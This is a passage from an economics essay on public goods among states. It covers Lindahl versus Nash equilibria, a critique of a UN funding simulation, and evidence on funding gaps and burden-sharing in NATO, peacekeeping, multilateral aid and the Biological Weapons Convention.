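The last two outcomes provide more of the good than the Lindahl equilibrium but have a smaller joint payoff, because the big country contributes too large a share. Its last unit costs 3.25, while another unit from the small country would cost 1.67. Dividing the same total in the cheapest way would save about 0.125, which is nearly all of the difference in joint payoff. Without side payments, however, the small country would not agree to contribute the efficient amount. The outcome is efficient only in the weaker sense that no other set of contributions would leave both countries better off. The countries still obtain about two-thirds of the gain possible with side payments.

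Bargaining and the Cheap-Riding Efficient Equilibrium give almost the same result here, and Chen and Zeckhauser say they did not choose the numbers to make them match. Dijkstra and Nentjes prove that the two coincide exactly for two countries with quadratic costs and linear or quadratic benefits. With more than two countries, those with high benefits and low costs do better under the Lindahl method than by bargaining. Gul and Pesendorfer (2020), in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule*, find a more general link between bargaining and Lindahl equilibrium. They treat a bargaining problem as an economy in which everyone has the same budget for buying public goods, and the solution they derive includes Nash's.

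Perets, Shitovitz and Spiegel (2012), in *Trading equilibrium in a public good economy with smooth preferences*, proposed nearly the same scheme for contributions in money. They prove that their trading equilibrium is unique, efficient and strictly preferred by everyone to the Nash equilibrium. Their model can include a few influential members alongside a mass of very small ones. Shami and Lazebnik extend it to several public goods at once, which suits the UN better, but the short proof of uniqueness in Shami and Lazebnik's main text is weak. It compares two Nash equilibria as if a country could move the group from one to the other, but the definition of a Nash equilibrium rules out only gains from a change by one country alone.

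Example A shows how the trading equilibrium divides the burden. With incomes of 8 and 12, both countries consume 6.67 at the Nash equilibrium, and the public good is also 6.67. Since they have the same tastes and start with the same bundle, each pays half of any addition. They raise the good to 10 and consume 5 each, so the poorer country gives 3 and the richer one 7. In Lindahl's original scheme each would give half its income, 4 and 6. The trading equilibrium therefore preserves the advantage that the poorer country had when both acted alone, which is a condition of its consent.

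Chen and Zeckhauser describe joining as each country's best choice, but they assume that a single refusal cancels the whole agreement. This assumption is natural with two countries, but with fifty, the other forty-nine might still gain from going ahead, and a country that expected them to would have a reason to stay out. Countries that have joined also have a reason to cheat. In Example B, if its partner kept its promise, the big country would do best by cutting its contribution from 1.62 to 1.31, and the small one by cutting from 0.21 to 0.07.

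### When everyone gains from the Lindahl equilibrium

Lindahl's original scheme sometimes needs no correction. Buchholz, Cornes and Peters (2004), in *Lindahl vs. Cournot Nash*, break the move from the Nash equilibrium to Lindahl's scheme into two effects. The group provides more of a good that was in short supply, which benefits every country. The cost shares also change, which benefits some and hurts others. Any contributor whose share stays the same or falls must therefore gain. In Example A with incomes of 8 and 12, the poorer country's share rises from 20% to 40%, and its payoff falls from 1.90 to 1.84. The richer country's payoff rises to 2.05.

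With these payoffs and two countries, both gain from moving from the Nash to the Lindahl equilibrium only if each has between four-ninths and five-ninths of their joint income. If that income is 20, the poorer country needs at least 8.89. In *Cournot-Nash and Lindahl Equilibria in Pure Public Good Economies* (1998), Shitovitz and Spiegel prove that the richest country always prefers the Lindahl equilibrium, for any number of countries that share the same tastes of this kind. It does so because the other countries leave most of the cost to it in the Nash equilibrium.

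Equal incomes are not the right target when countries value the public good differently. In Buchholz and colleagues' two-country example, the income split that leaves both cost shares unchanged gives the country that values the public good more only about 61% of the other's income. Such a country already pays more than its share at the Nash equilibrium, so it has more to gain from a new division of the costs.

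Danziger (1976), in *A graphic representation of the Nash and Lindahl equilibria in an economy*, argued that moving from the Nash to the Lindahl equilibrium benefits everyone if the economy is large enough. Buchholz and colleagues give a short proof for groups that grow by adding copies of the same countries. As members join, the Nash total falls further below the efficient amount, so the gain from having more of the good eventually outweighs any increase in a country's cost share.

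Every country can gain from moving from the Nash to the Lindahl equilibrium even when the group is small. With the payoffs of Example A and two countries with incomes of 5 and 15, the poorer one gives nothing at the Nash equilibrium and loses from the move. With two countries of each type, the poorer ones are indifferent. With three of each, the total rises from 11.25 to 30 and all six countries gain. Buchholz and colleagues show that with these payoffs, three copies of each country are enough for all to gain, whatever the starting distribution of income. All ten countries in the group with incomes from 1 to 10 also gain, including the poorest, which must start giving half its income but benefits because the total rises from 6.8 to 27.5.

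Buchholz and colleagues also prove that, for any number of countries, there is a distribution of income under which only one country gains from Lindahl payments. In that case, one country is rich enough to provide all of the good, and the others are so poor that they would pay almost nothing for more of it. The UN has many members with very unequal incomes, so the theory does not determine how many of them would accept a Lindahl scale of payments.

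Shitovitz and Spiegel (2001), in *Stable Provision vs. Cournot–Nash Equilibria in Pure Public Good Economies*, prove that any finite group of countries has an efficient agreement that all of them prefer to the Nash equilibrium. The agreement they find lies in the core, meaning that no subgroup could do better by leaving and providing the good for itself. Cooperation in this model therefore does not fail for lack of an acceptable agreement.

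### Why states might hide what they gain

Setting Lindahl shares requires knowing what the good is worth to each country. A government that expects to pay according to the value it reports has a reason to understate that value. Samuelson raised this objection in 1954 to paying for public goods by voluntary exchange. Hammond quotes his summary: "The solution 'exists'; the problem is how to 'find' it." Samuelson considered teaching people to report their valuations honestly, but concluded that one could not expect them to do so.

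With the payoffs in Example A, a country that reports a weight of a on the public good pays the share a of its income, whatever the other country reports. The true weight is ½, so two honest countries with incomes of 10 pay 5 each. If one of them reports a quarter instead, it pays 2.5 and the total falls to 7.5. Its own payoff rises from 1.96 to 2.01, while the honest country's falls to 1.81. Choosing a report therefore amounts to choosing a contribution, and if both countries report strategically, each claims a weight of one-third and pays 3.33, as in the Nash equilibrium.

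Dijkstra and Nentjes accept the objection but think two things weaken it. A country that knows little about the others' valuations takes a risk when it misreports its own, because an honest answer serves it best at any given cost share. In Example A this risk is small, since a slight understatement benefits a country as long as the other contributes anything. They also argue that citizens would punish a government that cheated. This is plausible for climate policy, which they have in mind and on which many voters hold strong views, but few voters would notice a misleading bid for the budget of a disease surveillance network.

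Economists have also designed rules under which participants gain nothing by misreporting, the best known being those of Groves and Ledyard (1977) and Walker (1981). Under Walker's rule, a participant's cost share depends only on what the others announce, so it cannot lower its share by claiming to want less. The Nash equilibrium under this rule is the Lindahl allocation. But participants have to find that equilibrium, and in *Bartering Games in the Kolm Triangle*, van Essen reports that laboratory tests of both rules have not been encouraging. As an alternative, Dijkstra and Nentjes suggest matching, in which countries promise to top up one another's gifts, because it leads to the same outcome without asking anyone how much they value the good.

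Researchers can also infer valuations from past behaviour, as Shami and Lazebnik do from national budgets and past gifts in their simulation of UN funding. This works better for contributors than for free riders. A government that gives nothing may place no value on the good, or it may value another dollar of it at 90 cents, which is just too little to make it contribute.

Schemes that start from the Nash equilibrium give governments another reason to mislead, because each country's baseline affects its final share. Suppose one of the two equal countries in Example A cuts its gift from 3.33 to 2.33 before talks begin and the other doesn't react. The trading equilibrium still raises total giving to 10, but the country that cut its gift consumes 5.35 instead of 5, and the other consumes 4.65.

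## How large the gap is: estimates and their weaknesses

Measuring the gap for real states requires knowing what each would gain from more of the public good, and no government publishes that. Shami and Lazebnik infer it from states' past spending. Climate economists estimate it from the damage that warming does to each region. Health experts mostly don't estimate it and instead add up the cost of what countries need.

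### A simulation of UN funding

Shami and Lazebnik's simulation covers the 138 states for which they had figures on both national budgets and payments to the UN. The states share ten public goods, each provided by one UN body, such as the World Food Programme, UNICEF or the WHO. Each state also has ten ministries, which benefit only its own people. Past budgets determine the weights in each state's payoff, so a state that has given a lot to the World Food Programme gets a high weight on that body.

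In each round of Shami and Lazebnik's simulation, every state chooses the best split of its budget, given what the others are doing. The rounds end in a Nash equilibrium, which the researchers use to represent how states fund the UN today. An algorithm then looks for the trading equilibrium, in which each state keeps its Nash contribution and pays an individual share of whatever the group adds. Shami and Lazebnik ran the simulation 100 times with slightly different starting conditions.

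Average utility at the Nash equilibrium was 94.1% of its level at the trading equilibrium, so cooperation raised it by about 6%. Individual states gained between 2.5% and 7.5%. The share of states that paid nothing fell from 2.02% to 1.38%. The United States and China paid slightly less than at the Nash equilibrium and still gained.

The 6% is a change in utility, which can differ greatly from the change in money. In Example A, each country's payoff at the Nash equilibrium is 97% of its payoff at the joint optimum, although the countries supply only 67% of the efficient amount. With ten such countries, the payoff is still 80%, but supply falls to 18%. The payoff percentages also depend on the units. If we measure Example A's incomes in millions of dollars instead of billions, the 97% becomes 99%, though the countries are the same. A figure of 0.941 is therefore compatible with either a small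 or a very large shortfall in UN budgets, and Shami and Lazebnik's main text gives no dollar total for either equilibrium.

The formula for a state's payoff raises a more basic problem. In simplified notation it is

u = Σ ζⱼYⱼ + Σ (αₖxₖ + βₖ ln xₖ),

where Yⱼ is the total budget of UN body j, xₖ is the state's spending on its own ministry k, and ζ, α and β are the weights. Another dollar for body j is worth ζⱼ to the state however large that body's budget already is. The state therefore spends on each ministry until another dollar there is worth no more than a dollar for its favourite UN body, and the gifts of other states don't affect the decision. States still give too little, but none of them cuts back when the others give more, which is the reaction at the centre of the standard theory.

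The formula also implies that a state gives to only one UN body. If a dollar for the WHO is worth 0.3 and a dollar for UNICEF 0.2, that difference stays the same however much the state gives to the WHO, so UNICEF gets nothing. A state that gives anything would also give that one body every further dollar of its national budget. Real donors spread their money over several agencies, so the formula can't reproduce the payments that Shami and Lazebnik used to estimate it. The formula also violates a condition of their proofs, that a further dollar for a public good is worth less as the total grows.

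The error may be in the printed formula rather than the simulation. Shami and Lazebnik write that they estimated the weights on UN bodies with the same function as the weights on ministries, and that function includes a logarithm. If their code has a logarithmic term for the UN bodies too, this objection doesn't apply, but readers can't tell which version produced the 6%.

### What past payments reveal

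Inferring preferences from payments would remain a problem even with better code. Shami and Lazebnik apply the Nash assumption only to gifts beyond dues, but their data don't separate the two, and they acknowledge that a state may be paying more than it would like. The problem is clearest for peacekeeping, which is funded almost entirely by dues, so a state's payments mostly reflect the formula for sharing the bill.

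Example A shows how this distorts the estimate. Suppose dues oblige each of the two equal countries to pay 4, more than the 3.33 they would choose. The total is then 8, or 80% of the efficient 10. A researcher who assumed that each country chose to pay 4 would infer that it puts a weight of 0.57 on the public good instead of 0.5. The efficient total would then appear to be 11.4, and the countries would seem to supply only 70% of it. Free riders bias the estimate in the other direction, because a state that gives nothing appears to place no value on the good. Without separate figures for dues and gifts, we can't tell which error is larger.

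Dues probably also explain why the simulation starts with so few free riders. UN members owe dues by law, so very few pay nothing. The fall in the share of free riders from 2.02% to 1.38% amounts to less than one state out of 138. Shami and Lazebnik report that the fall is statistically significant, but their test compares runs of the simulation, so adding runs could make almost any difference significant. The share of free riders also doesn't measure cheap riding, which matters far more in an organisation where nearly all members pay something.

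It is also odd that the United States and China pay less than their Nash contributions. In a trading equilibrium, that can happen only if the budgets of some UN bodies shrink, and Shami and Lazebnik do not name any that would. Their existence proof defines the equilibrium differently, as the allocation with the largest sum of utilities that leaves no state worse off, and their algorithm may have found that allocation instead. Their list of UN bodies includes both "DPO" and "UN-DPO", which looks like the Department of Peace Operations entered twice.

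Because of these problems, the 6% is not a usable estimate of how far UN funding falls short. Correcting them would take separate records of dues and gifts, and some evidence, other than payments, of what states gain.

### Climate models

Climate economists estimate how much warming would reduce each region's output, and from this they calculate how much that region would cut its emissions if it acted only in its own interest. The best-known model for this is RICE, the Regional Integrated model of Climate and the Economy. William Nordhaus and Zili Yang published its first version in 1996.

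According to *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), economists have solved the 1996 and 2020 versions of RICE for an "open-loop" Nash equilibrium, in which each region counts only the damage to its own output and fixes its whole future path of emissions at the start. For the cooperative solution, they maximise a weighted sum of all the regions' utilities. *How Cooperation and Competition Arise in Regional Climate Policies* (2022) uses a method closer to Shami and Lazebnik's, in which regions repeatedly choose their best response to one another. In numerical tests, the regions' choices settled at the open-loop Nash equilibrium.

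The gap between the two solutions depends mainly on how the damage is spread among countries. Economists call the harm done by one more ton of carbon dioxide the social cost of carbon. A government acting alone counts only the part that falls on its own country, the national cost, while a cooperating group counts the global cost. Suppose each ton does the same damage and the cost of a further cut rises in proportion to the cuts already made. A region that suffers a fifth of the damage and acts alone then makes a fifth of the cuts it would make under cooperation. If three regions suffer 50%, 30% and 20% of the damage, and each has the same share of the opportunities to cut as of the damage, they achieve 38% of the cooperative cut by acting separately.

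This arithmetic also implies that models with a few large regions understate the gap, unless the countries within each region act together. For example, if ten equal countries together suffer 20% of the damage, a model that treats them as one region with one government has that region make 20% of its cooperative cut. With ten separate governments, each country would count only 2% of the damage and make 2% of its own cooperative cut.

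Climate models have a clear advantage over the UN simulation because they calculate the Nash equilibrium instead of assuming that it describes the present, so researchers can compare it with what governments actually do. But the result depends on damage estimates that economists dispute. The method is also hard to apply to the UN, because nobody has a comparable estimate of what Uganda or Chile loses when a peacekeeping mission is a thousand soldiers short.

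### Pandemic preparedness: need against money

Estimates of the funding gap for pandemics usually compare what preparation would cost with what donors have paid. In 2021 an expert panel set up by the G20, a group of large economies, estimated that at least $15 billion a year in additional international funding was needed. The Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, began work in 2022 and gives poorer countries grants for surveillance, laboratories and health workers.

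The Pandemic Fund (2026) has awarded $1.4 billion over three funding rounds, less than a tenth of what the panel wanted for a single year. Countries asked for more than six times the money available. At a pledging event in Brazil two years after the fund's launch, donors' pledges had reached $982 million, just under half the target of at least $2 billion, according to Devex's *Pandemic Fund secures nearly half of its $2 billion target*.

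The Pandemic Fund (2026) reports a much larger figure, a portfolio of $11.5 billion for 67 projects in 128 countries, but most of that money comes from the recipient countries and other international partners. In its third round, the Fund allocated $499.6 million, alongside $1.56 billion from the countries' own budgets and $2.5 billion from international partners (Pandemic Fund 2026). It is hard to know how much of this money is new. If a development bank had already planned to lend Senegal money for laboratories, counting the loan as a result of the grant overstates the gain. Neutrality gives a reason to suspect such overstatement, because contributors who value the same good tend to replace one another's money.

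Neither the panel's estimate nor the countries' requests measure the joint optimum. A needs estimate gives the cost of reaching a chosen standard of readiness, whether or not the last dollar spent meets the Samuelson condition. Part of the panel's $15 billion might fail that condition, or a much larger sum might meet it. Grant requests are an even weaker guide. Applicants don't bear the full cost of what they ask for, and their requests mix national benefits with global ones, since a better laboratory mainly helps a country's own patients.

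The money the Fund has raised also understates what states spend on preparedness, because governments pay for it through the WHO, direct aid and domestic spending as well. The comparison is still useful for judging scale. Even if the panel had overstated the need fivefold, the Fund's grants would cover less than half of one year's requirement.

### Whose benefits count

All these comparisons depend on whose benefits economists add up and, even among living people, on how much each person's benefits count. If economists measure benefits by willingness to pay, rich countries count for more because they can afford to pay more for the same protection. In RICE, the weights on regional utilities also affect how much each region counts. If they favour poor regions, the cooperative solution requires larger emissions cuts from rich ones.

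Future generations make a bigger difference. The economist Todd Sandler has studied public goods whose benefits pass from one generation to the next. Smallpox eradication is one, since people born today still benefit from it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord argue that protection against human extinction is the extreme case, because it benefits everyone who might live afterwards. Those people can't vote or contribute, so their interests affect today's payments only to the extent that living people care about them.

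Suppose that in Example B, people not yet born also benefit from the total M, and the two governments ignore them. The Nash total stays at 1.458, but the joint optimum rises.

| Benefit to future people | Joint optimum | Nash total as a share of it |
|---|---|---|
| Not counted | 1.77 | 82% |
| Equal to that of the living | 2.50 | 58% |
| Nine times that of the living | 5.59 | 26% |

The gap widens here only because the governments neglect future people. If each government counted its own future citizens in full, the Nash total and the joint optimum would rise by the same proportion, and the ratio would stay at 82%. Governments care somewhat about their citizens' grandchildren, so the true figure for a long-lasting good lies between these two cases. Even governments that counted their own future citizens in full would still free ride, because they would ignore the future citizens of other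 countries.

Two disputes affect how much the future should count. The first is about discounting, which means giving later benefits less weight. A benefit of $100 a century from now is worth about $5 today at a discount rate of 3% a year, and $37 at 1%. Some economists defend a positive rate by arguing that future people will probably be richer, but that reason fails for disasters that would leave them poorer or prevent them from existing. The second dispute is about whether the future lives that extinction would prevent count as a loss. Bostrom and Ord think they do, while some philosophers hold that nobody is harmed by never being born. On the latter view, preventing extinction mainly benefits the people who would otherwise die in the disaster.

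Living people might object to paying for benefits that mostly reach their descendants, but governments can borrow and leave part of the debt to later taxpayers, so in principle both the living and the unborn can gain. A government that borrows for its own roads can expect its own taxpayers to benefit, but if it borrows for disease control, much of the benefit goes to other countries' taxpayers, so the free-rider problem returns.

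### The budget of the Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development and stockpiling of germ weapons. It protects people alive today and, if an engineered disease could do lasting damage to humanity, many later generations too. *Biological Weapons Convention*, a guide to the treaty, lists 187 member states as of September 2024 and an annual budget of just over $2.1 million, or about $11,000 per member. That budget covers the whole Convention, including a small Implementation Support Unit in Geneva. The United Nations' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) records that five staff members and an intern from the unit served the members' meeting in December 2025.

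The body that enforces the ban on chemical weapons has an annual budget of $91 million but is missing a quarter of it, mainly because the United States has not paid (Deutsch, 2026, *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*). The missing money alone is more than ten times the yearly budget of the Biological Weapons Convention. Much of the difference between the two budgets exists because the chemical weapons treaty has inspectors and the biological one has none. Member states chose not to give the biological treaty inspectors, so comparing the budgets does not cleanly measure underpayment.

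The dues also leave out some of what states spend. *Voluntary contributions support BWC implementation*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), describes voluntary support beyond the dues. For example, after several African members said they needed help applying the treaty at home, the support unit sought money from an African initiative of the Global Partnership, a group of states that works against the spread of weapons of mass destruction.

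A simple calculation shows why separate governments might stop at such a low figure. Suppose another $1 million a year for the Convention would cut the yearly chance of a $1 trillion epidemic by one in a million. The expected saving for the world is $1 million, so the spending just meets the Samuelson condition. A country that would suffer 5% of the loss expects to save only $50,000, and it would pay the full $1 million only if the money cut the risk twenty times as much. If we also count losses to future people, and these are nine times the losses to the living, a cut of one in ten million would justify the spending.

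Nobody knows whether an extra million dollars would reduce the risk by that much, and money is not the only thing the Convention lacks. At the 2022 review conference, the members added one post to the support unit until 2027 and agreed to share the costs by a version of the UN's scale of dues, according to the United Nations record. CBW Events (2025) reports that they have not properly discussed the budget since. The members decide by consensus, so a single state can block a proposal. In December 2025 they failed to agree on a programme of work or on rules of procedure, a dispute that a larger budget would not have settled, and they held their final session on the first of three scheduled days.

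## Who carries the burden: large states, small states and free riders

When governments decide alone, the pure model predicts that the good will be underfunded and that large states will pay more than in proportion to their size. Researchers can test the second prediction without knowing what the good is worth, because they need only records of what states pay and a measure of how big the states are. They have tested it on armies, peacekeeping missions, aid agencies and climate pledges, and the results differ by type of organization.

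### Measuring a burden

The simplest measure of a state's burden is its contribution divided by its national income. In 1964 the United States spent 9% of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7%, so by this measure the American burden was about five times as heavy.

To test the exploitation hypothesis, researchers rank the members of a group by national income, rank them again by burden, and check how well the two rankings agree. The usual statistic is the Spearman rank correlation,

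ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of states and d is the difference between a state's two ranks. It equals 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if they are opposite, and about 0 if they are unrelated. A clearly positive value supports the hypothesis, and a clearly negative one means that small states carry the heavier burden.

Another approach compares each state's share of the cost with its share of the benefits. Researchers can't observe the benefits directly, so they use proxies. For NATO, Sandler and Murdoch (2000), in *On Sharing NATO Defense Burdens in the 1990s and Beyond*, average each ally's share of the alliance's GDP, population and exposed borders, meaning its coastline and its frontiers with non-members. They then use a Wilcoxon signed-rank test to check whether cost shares and benefit shares differ systematically across the allies.

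Governments disagree over how to measure burden-sharing because each measure makes some countries' contributions look better. Successive American administrations have pointed to defence spending as a share of GDP, while European allies have preferred measures that include peacekeeping and shared facilities. *NATO Burden-Sharing* (Hartley and Sandler, 1999) reviews alternatives that also count economic aid and contributions to UN humanitarian operations.

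None of these measures shows whether the group pays enough in total. Ten identical countries that each decide alone bear equal burdens but still supply far too little of the good.

### NATO in the 1960s

Olson and Zeckhauser ran the first test, using 1964 data to rank 14 NATO members by GNP and by the share of GNP they spent on their militaries. The United States ranked first on both measures and Luxembourg last, and Britain, France, the Netherlands and Norway also held the same place on each. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.49. Olson and Zeckhauser judged this significant at the 5% level, using a one-sided test that counts only positive correlations as evidence. A stricter two-sided test would put the probability of so strong a result arising by chance at about 7.5%. Olson and Zeckhauser's 1960 figures gave a higher correlation, 0.635.

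Portugal accounts for more than half of the total squared rank difference of 232. It had the second-smallest economy but the second-heaviest burden, 7.7% of national product, because of its war in Angola. Without Portugal, the rank correlation would be 0.73. With so few countries, one state's private reasons for spending can hide much of the pattern.

The larger allies also tended to be richer per head, which could have explained why they spent more. Olson and Zeckhauser checked this with a different rank statistic, Kendall's tau, and found that the correlation between size and spending did not fall when they held income per head constant.

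They found the opposite pattern in NATO's spending on common pipelines, depots and similar facilities. The allies split these costs by negotiated percentages, whereas each paid for its own army. The correlation between national income and the fraction of it spent on these facilities was −0.538, so the smaller allies tended to carry the heavier burden relative to their income. The table gives shares of the alliance's totals in 1960, calculated from Olson and Zeckhauser's published data.

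| Ally | Share of national income | Share of military budgets | Share of infrastructure costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 63% | 74% | 37% |
| Germany | 7.9% | 3.7% | 13.8% |
| Denmark | 0.7% | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| Norway | 0.5% | 0.3% | 2.2% |

How the allies split a cost affects each one's incentive to spend more. An ally pays the full cost of any extra tank it buys, but under the infrastructure agreement Norway paid about 2 cents of each extra dollar, so it had much less reason to hold back. The agreement resembles Lindahl's scheme, except that the allies bargained over their percentage shares instead of matching them to each country's benefit.

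Other factors besides the negotiated percentages also contributed to the reversal. Host countries in continental Europe eventually owned the facilities NATO built there, and the construction brought in foreign currency. The sums were also small, so a small ally could gain prestige cheaply by offering to pay a larger share. Olson and Zeckhauser could not separate these effects from the effect of splitting the cost.

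In 1963 Irving Kravis and Michael Davenport found little basis for the American complaint of paying too much for international cooperation. Olson and Zeckhauser noticed that differences in how organizations share costs could settle this disagreement. Most of the bodies Kravis and Davenport examined, including the Universal Postal Union and the UN, divide their costs by percentages, and Olson and Zeckhauser's theory does not predict that small states will exploit large ones in such bodies.

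### NATO since 1967

Later researchers repeated the test and found significant positive correlations for the years up to 1966, but for the rest of the century they found one only in 1973. Sandler and Murdoch found no significant correlation in any year from 1988 to 1999.

Sandler and Murdoch trace the break to a change of strategy. Until 1967 NATO planned to answer a Soviet attack with American nuclear weapons. That threat protected Italy and Norway alike, and extending it to another ally did not weaken it, so it came close to being a pure public good. In 1967 NATO adopted "flexible response", which called for responding in proportion to an attack and relying more on conventional forces. Soldiers on Norway's border did little to protect Italy, and an ally with a weak army might invite an attack on its own territory. Defence spending now yielded joint products, and much of the benefit went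 to the country that paid.

The timing fits this explanation, but rivalry between members also weakened the correlation. In 1999 Greece and Turkey had the heaviest defence burdens in NATO, at 4.3% and 4.0% of GDP. Sandler and Shimizu, in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010*, attribute this to their rivalry with each other, but a rank test counts this spending as a contribution to the alliance.

Sandler and Shimizu extended the tests to a period in which NATO fought in Afghanistan and took in many new members. The correlation between GDP and the share of GDP spent on defence was 0.14 in 1999 and −0.02 in 2009. It rose to 0.27 in 2010, when many of the poorer allies cut their budgets, but was still not significant. When Sandler and Shimizu held income per head constant, they found a correlation of 0.39 in 2004, which is significant at the 5% level, and weaker signs of exploitation in 2005, 2006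 and 2010.

The rank test does not capture the growth in the American share. From 2003 the United States spent a larger fraction of its GDP on defence than any other ally, so the rise in that fraction from 3.7% to 4.6% by 2010 did not affect the correlation. Its share of all NATO military spending rose from 55.5% in 1999 to 68.4% in 2010.

Comparing costs with benefits has a similar weakness. In 1999 the United States paid 55.5% of the cost and, by Sandler and Shimizu's estimate, received 26% of the benefits, yet they found no systematic mismatch across the 18 allies. When they measured benefits by GDP, population and exposed borders, they did find a systematic mismatch in every year from 2003. By 2010 only the United States and Britain were paying more than their benefit shares.

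The size of these mismatches between benefits and costs depends heavily on the proxies used to measure benefits. Sandler and Shimizu credit Canada with about 17% of NATO's benefits, many times its share of the cost, largely because its coastline is so long. They also caution that some American spending serves interests outside NATO, in which case it doesn't subsidize the allies.

The pattern of the 1960s appears more clearly when researchers count more than defence spending. Sandler and Shimizu added UN peacekeeping payments and foreign aid, and found a highly significant correlation of 0.54 in 2010. Kim and Sandler (2020), in *NATO at 70*, report clear evidence of exploitation for 2011–2017 using defence spending alone. Sandler and Murdoch predicted this return in 2000 because they expected NATO to spend more on missions such as those in Bosnia and Kosovo, which benefit all the allies whether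 or not they send troops.

In *NATO Security Burden Sharing, 1991–2020*, Kim and Sandler (2024) again combined defence, aid and peacekeeping, this time in a statistical model of how the allies influence one another. According to *A Spatiotemporal Analysis of NATO Member States' Defense Spending*, such models neglect how spending persists from year to year, and this omission weakens the case that free riding is widespread.

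NATO has tried to set the distribution of the burden by agreement. In 2014 the allies pledged to work towards spending at least 2% of GDP on defence by 2024, but only 11 of them met that level in 2023. At their summit in The Hague in June 2025 they raised the target to 5% by 2035, of which at least 3.5% is for core defence. The theory implies that small allies have the least interest in keeping to a proportional rule like this, but fear of Russia gives those near its border a private reason to spend.

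### Peacekeeping

Khanna, Sandler and Shimizu (1998), in *Sharing the Financial Burden for U.N. and NATO Peacekeeping, 1976-1996*, measured the share of GDP that states devoted to UN peacekeeping. They found that rich countries carried a disproportionate burden after the Cold War, with stronger evidence among NATO members than in two larger groups. The evidence became clearer when they included operations that the UN did not finance, and the pattern then also appeared in their largest group, whose members supplied 97% of the support for UN peacekeeping.

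The evidence for this pattern is weaker outside NATO. *UN peacekeeping as a public good*, a dissertation, compares four groups of UN members over 1975–96 and finds a growing burden on wealthy countries only in the NATO group and only in the first half of the 1990s.

The formula for UN peacekeeping dues charges the permanent members of the Security Council extra, so a rank test on these payments reflects the formula as much as any free riding. Operations outside the UN provide a better test, since states can choose whether to join and how much to spend. Results from these operations also suggest that large states carry a disproportionate share. *NATO Peacekeeping and Burden Sharing* (Shimizu and Sandler, 2003) covers both kinds of mission and finds that the large allies' disproportionate burden grew in the years before 2000.

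A state's size clearly affects how much of the burden it carries, but its wealth has no clear effect. Shimizu and Sandler (2002), in *Peacekeeping and Burden-Sharing, 1994-2000*, also ranked countries by income per head to see whether rich countries were paying for poor ones. They found some evidence of this in only two years, and only among NATO members when non-UN missions were included.

Khanna, Sandler and Shimizu (1999) found little evidence of free riding in UN peacekeeping, and in almost every case a country's income did not significantly affect its contributions. These findings are harder to reconcile with exploitation, but they can be consistent with it if larger states pay a higher fraction of their income than smaller ones and no state adjusts its payments much as its own income changes.

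### Aid agencies, where small donors often pay more

Early evidence suggested that foreign aid followed the NATO pattern. Olson and Zeckhauser found a correlation of 0.77 between rich countries' national income and the fraction of it they gave in grants and loans in 1960. For 1962, with different data on 12 countries, the correlation was 0.44 and not quite significant. Most of this money went directly from one government to another, often to present or former colonies.

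Later data on money given to multilateral agencies show a different pattern. Addison, McGillivray and Odedokun (2003), in *Donor Funding of Multilateral Aid Agencies*, studied 22 rich donor countries from 1970 to 2000. The table shows average shares of the donors' combined totals for 1970–99. IDA is the World Bank's International Development Association.

| Donor | Share of GDP | All multilateral aid | UN agencies | IDA |
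|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 38.5% | 22.0% | 26.9% | 25.0% |
| Japan | 16.1% | 13.6% | 10.5% | 18.0% |
| United Kingdom | 5.6% | 8.7% | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| Netherlands | 1.9% | 4.8% | 6.9% | 3.8% |
| Sweden | 1.4% | 3.9% | 8.3% | 3.6% |
| Denmark | 0.8% | 2.9% | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| Norway | 0.7% | 2.4% | 5.7% | 1.5% |
| New Zealand | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

Norway's share of contributions to the UN agencies was about eight times its share of GDP, while the United States' share of contributions was about two-thirds of its share of GDP. Addison and colleagues call this "reverse exploitation", because small donors carry the burden of large ones.

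Addison and colleagues tested this by estimating how a donor's share of the bill changes with its share of GDP when other features of the donor stay the same. An estimate of one means the two shares rise in step, and an estimate below one means small donors pay more than their share. Two versions of the model gave 0.77 and 0.68 for all multilateral aid, both well below one, and 0.98 and 0.80 for the UN agencies. They count the UN agencies as a clear case of reverse exploitation, but 0.98 is too close to one to support that.

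They describe IDA as an exception, with estimates of 1.13 and 1.09, which are close enough to one to be consistent with proportional payment. The estimates compare donors that give the same fraction of GDP in aid overall, which removes the main reason the United States pays so little. In the table, which doesn't make that adjustment, Sweden and Norway pay more than twice their share of GDP to IDA, and the United States pays about two-thirds of its share.

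Small size alone does not explain the pattern. New Zealand, Austria, Portugal and Spain all gave less than their share of GDP. Olson and Zeckhauser's rank test, applied to the 1970–99 averages for all 22 donors, gives a correlation of −0.16, far from significant. The reversal comes mainly from four unusually generous countries (Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden) at one end and the United States at the other.

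In population programmes, the way donors share the burden depends on the route the money takes. *Who Carries the Burden of Reproductive Health and AIDS Programs?* (van Dalen, 2006) covers 21 donors from 1983 to 2002. The United States had 38% of the donors' GDP and supplied 59% of the money given directly to recipient governments and 72% of the money sent through non-governmental organisations, but only 8% of the money for multilateral bodies. The Netherlands, with 1.7% of GDP, supplied 14% of the multilateral money, and Norway, with 0.7%, supplied 11%.

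Van Dalen estimates that, with income per head, religion, overall aid and other national features held constant, a donor whose share of GDP is 1% larger pays a 0.97% larger share of multilateral funding. The figures are 1.17% for NGOs and 1.29% for direct aid. He concludes that donors share the multilateral burden roughly in proportion to income, while large donors carry more than a proportional share of the rest.

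This conclusion depends on what van Dalen holds constant. With GDP share alone in the model, the multilateral figure falls to 0.77, which points to reverse exploitation. In the fuller model, having Lutheranism among a country's two main religions multiplies its share of the multilateral bill by more than seven, though he warns that religion may be a proxy for some other trait of the Scandinavian countries. The simple model describes who actually paid more relative to GDP, and there it was the small donors. The fuller model estimates who would pay more if donors had the same tastes and politics, and it does not show small donors paying more.

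### Why a small state might pay more

The pure model can produce reverse exploitation if a small country cares more about the good. Suppose a large country has an income of 20 and puts a weight of 5% on the public good, while a small one has an income of 5 and a weight of 20%. Their payoffs are otherwise as in Example A. Alone, each would give 1. In the Nash equilibrium, the large country gives 0.21 and the small one gives 0.83. The small country pays most of the total because it cuts its gift by only 80 cents for each dollar the other gives, while the large country cuts its gift by 95 cents.

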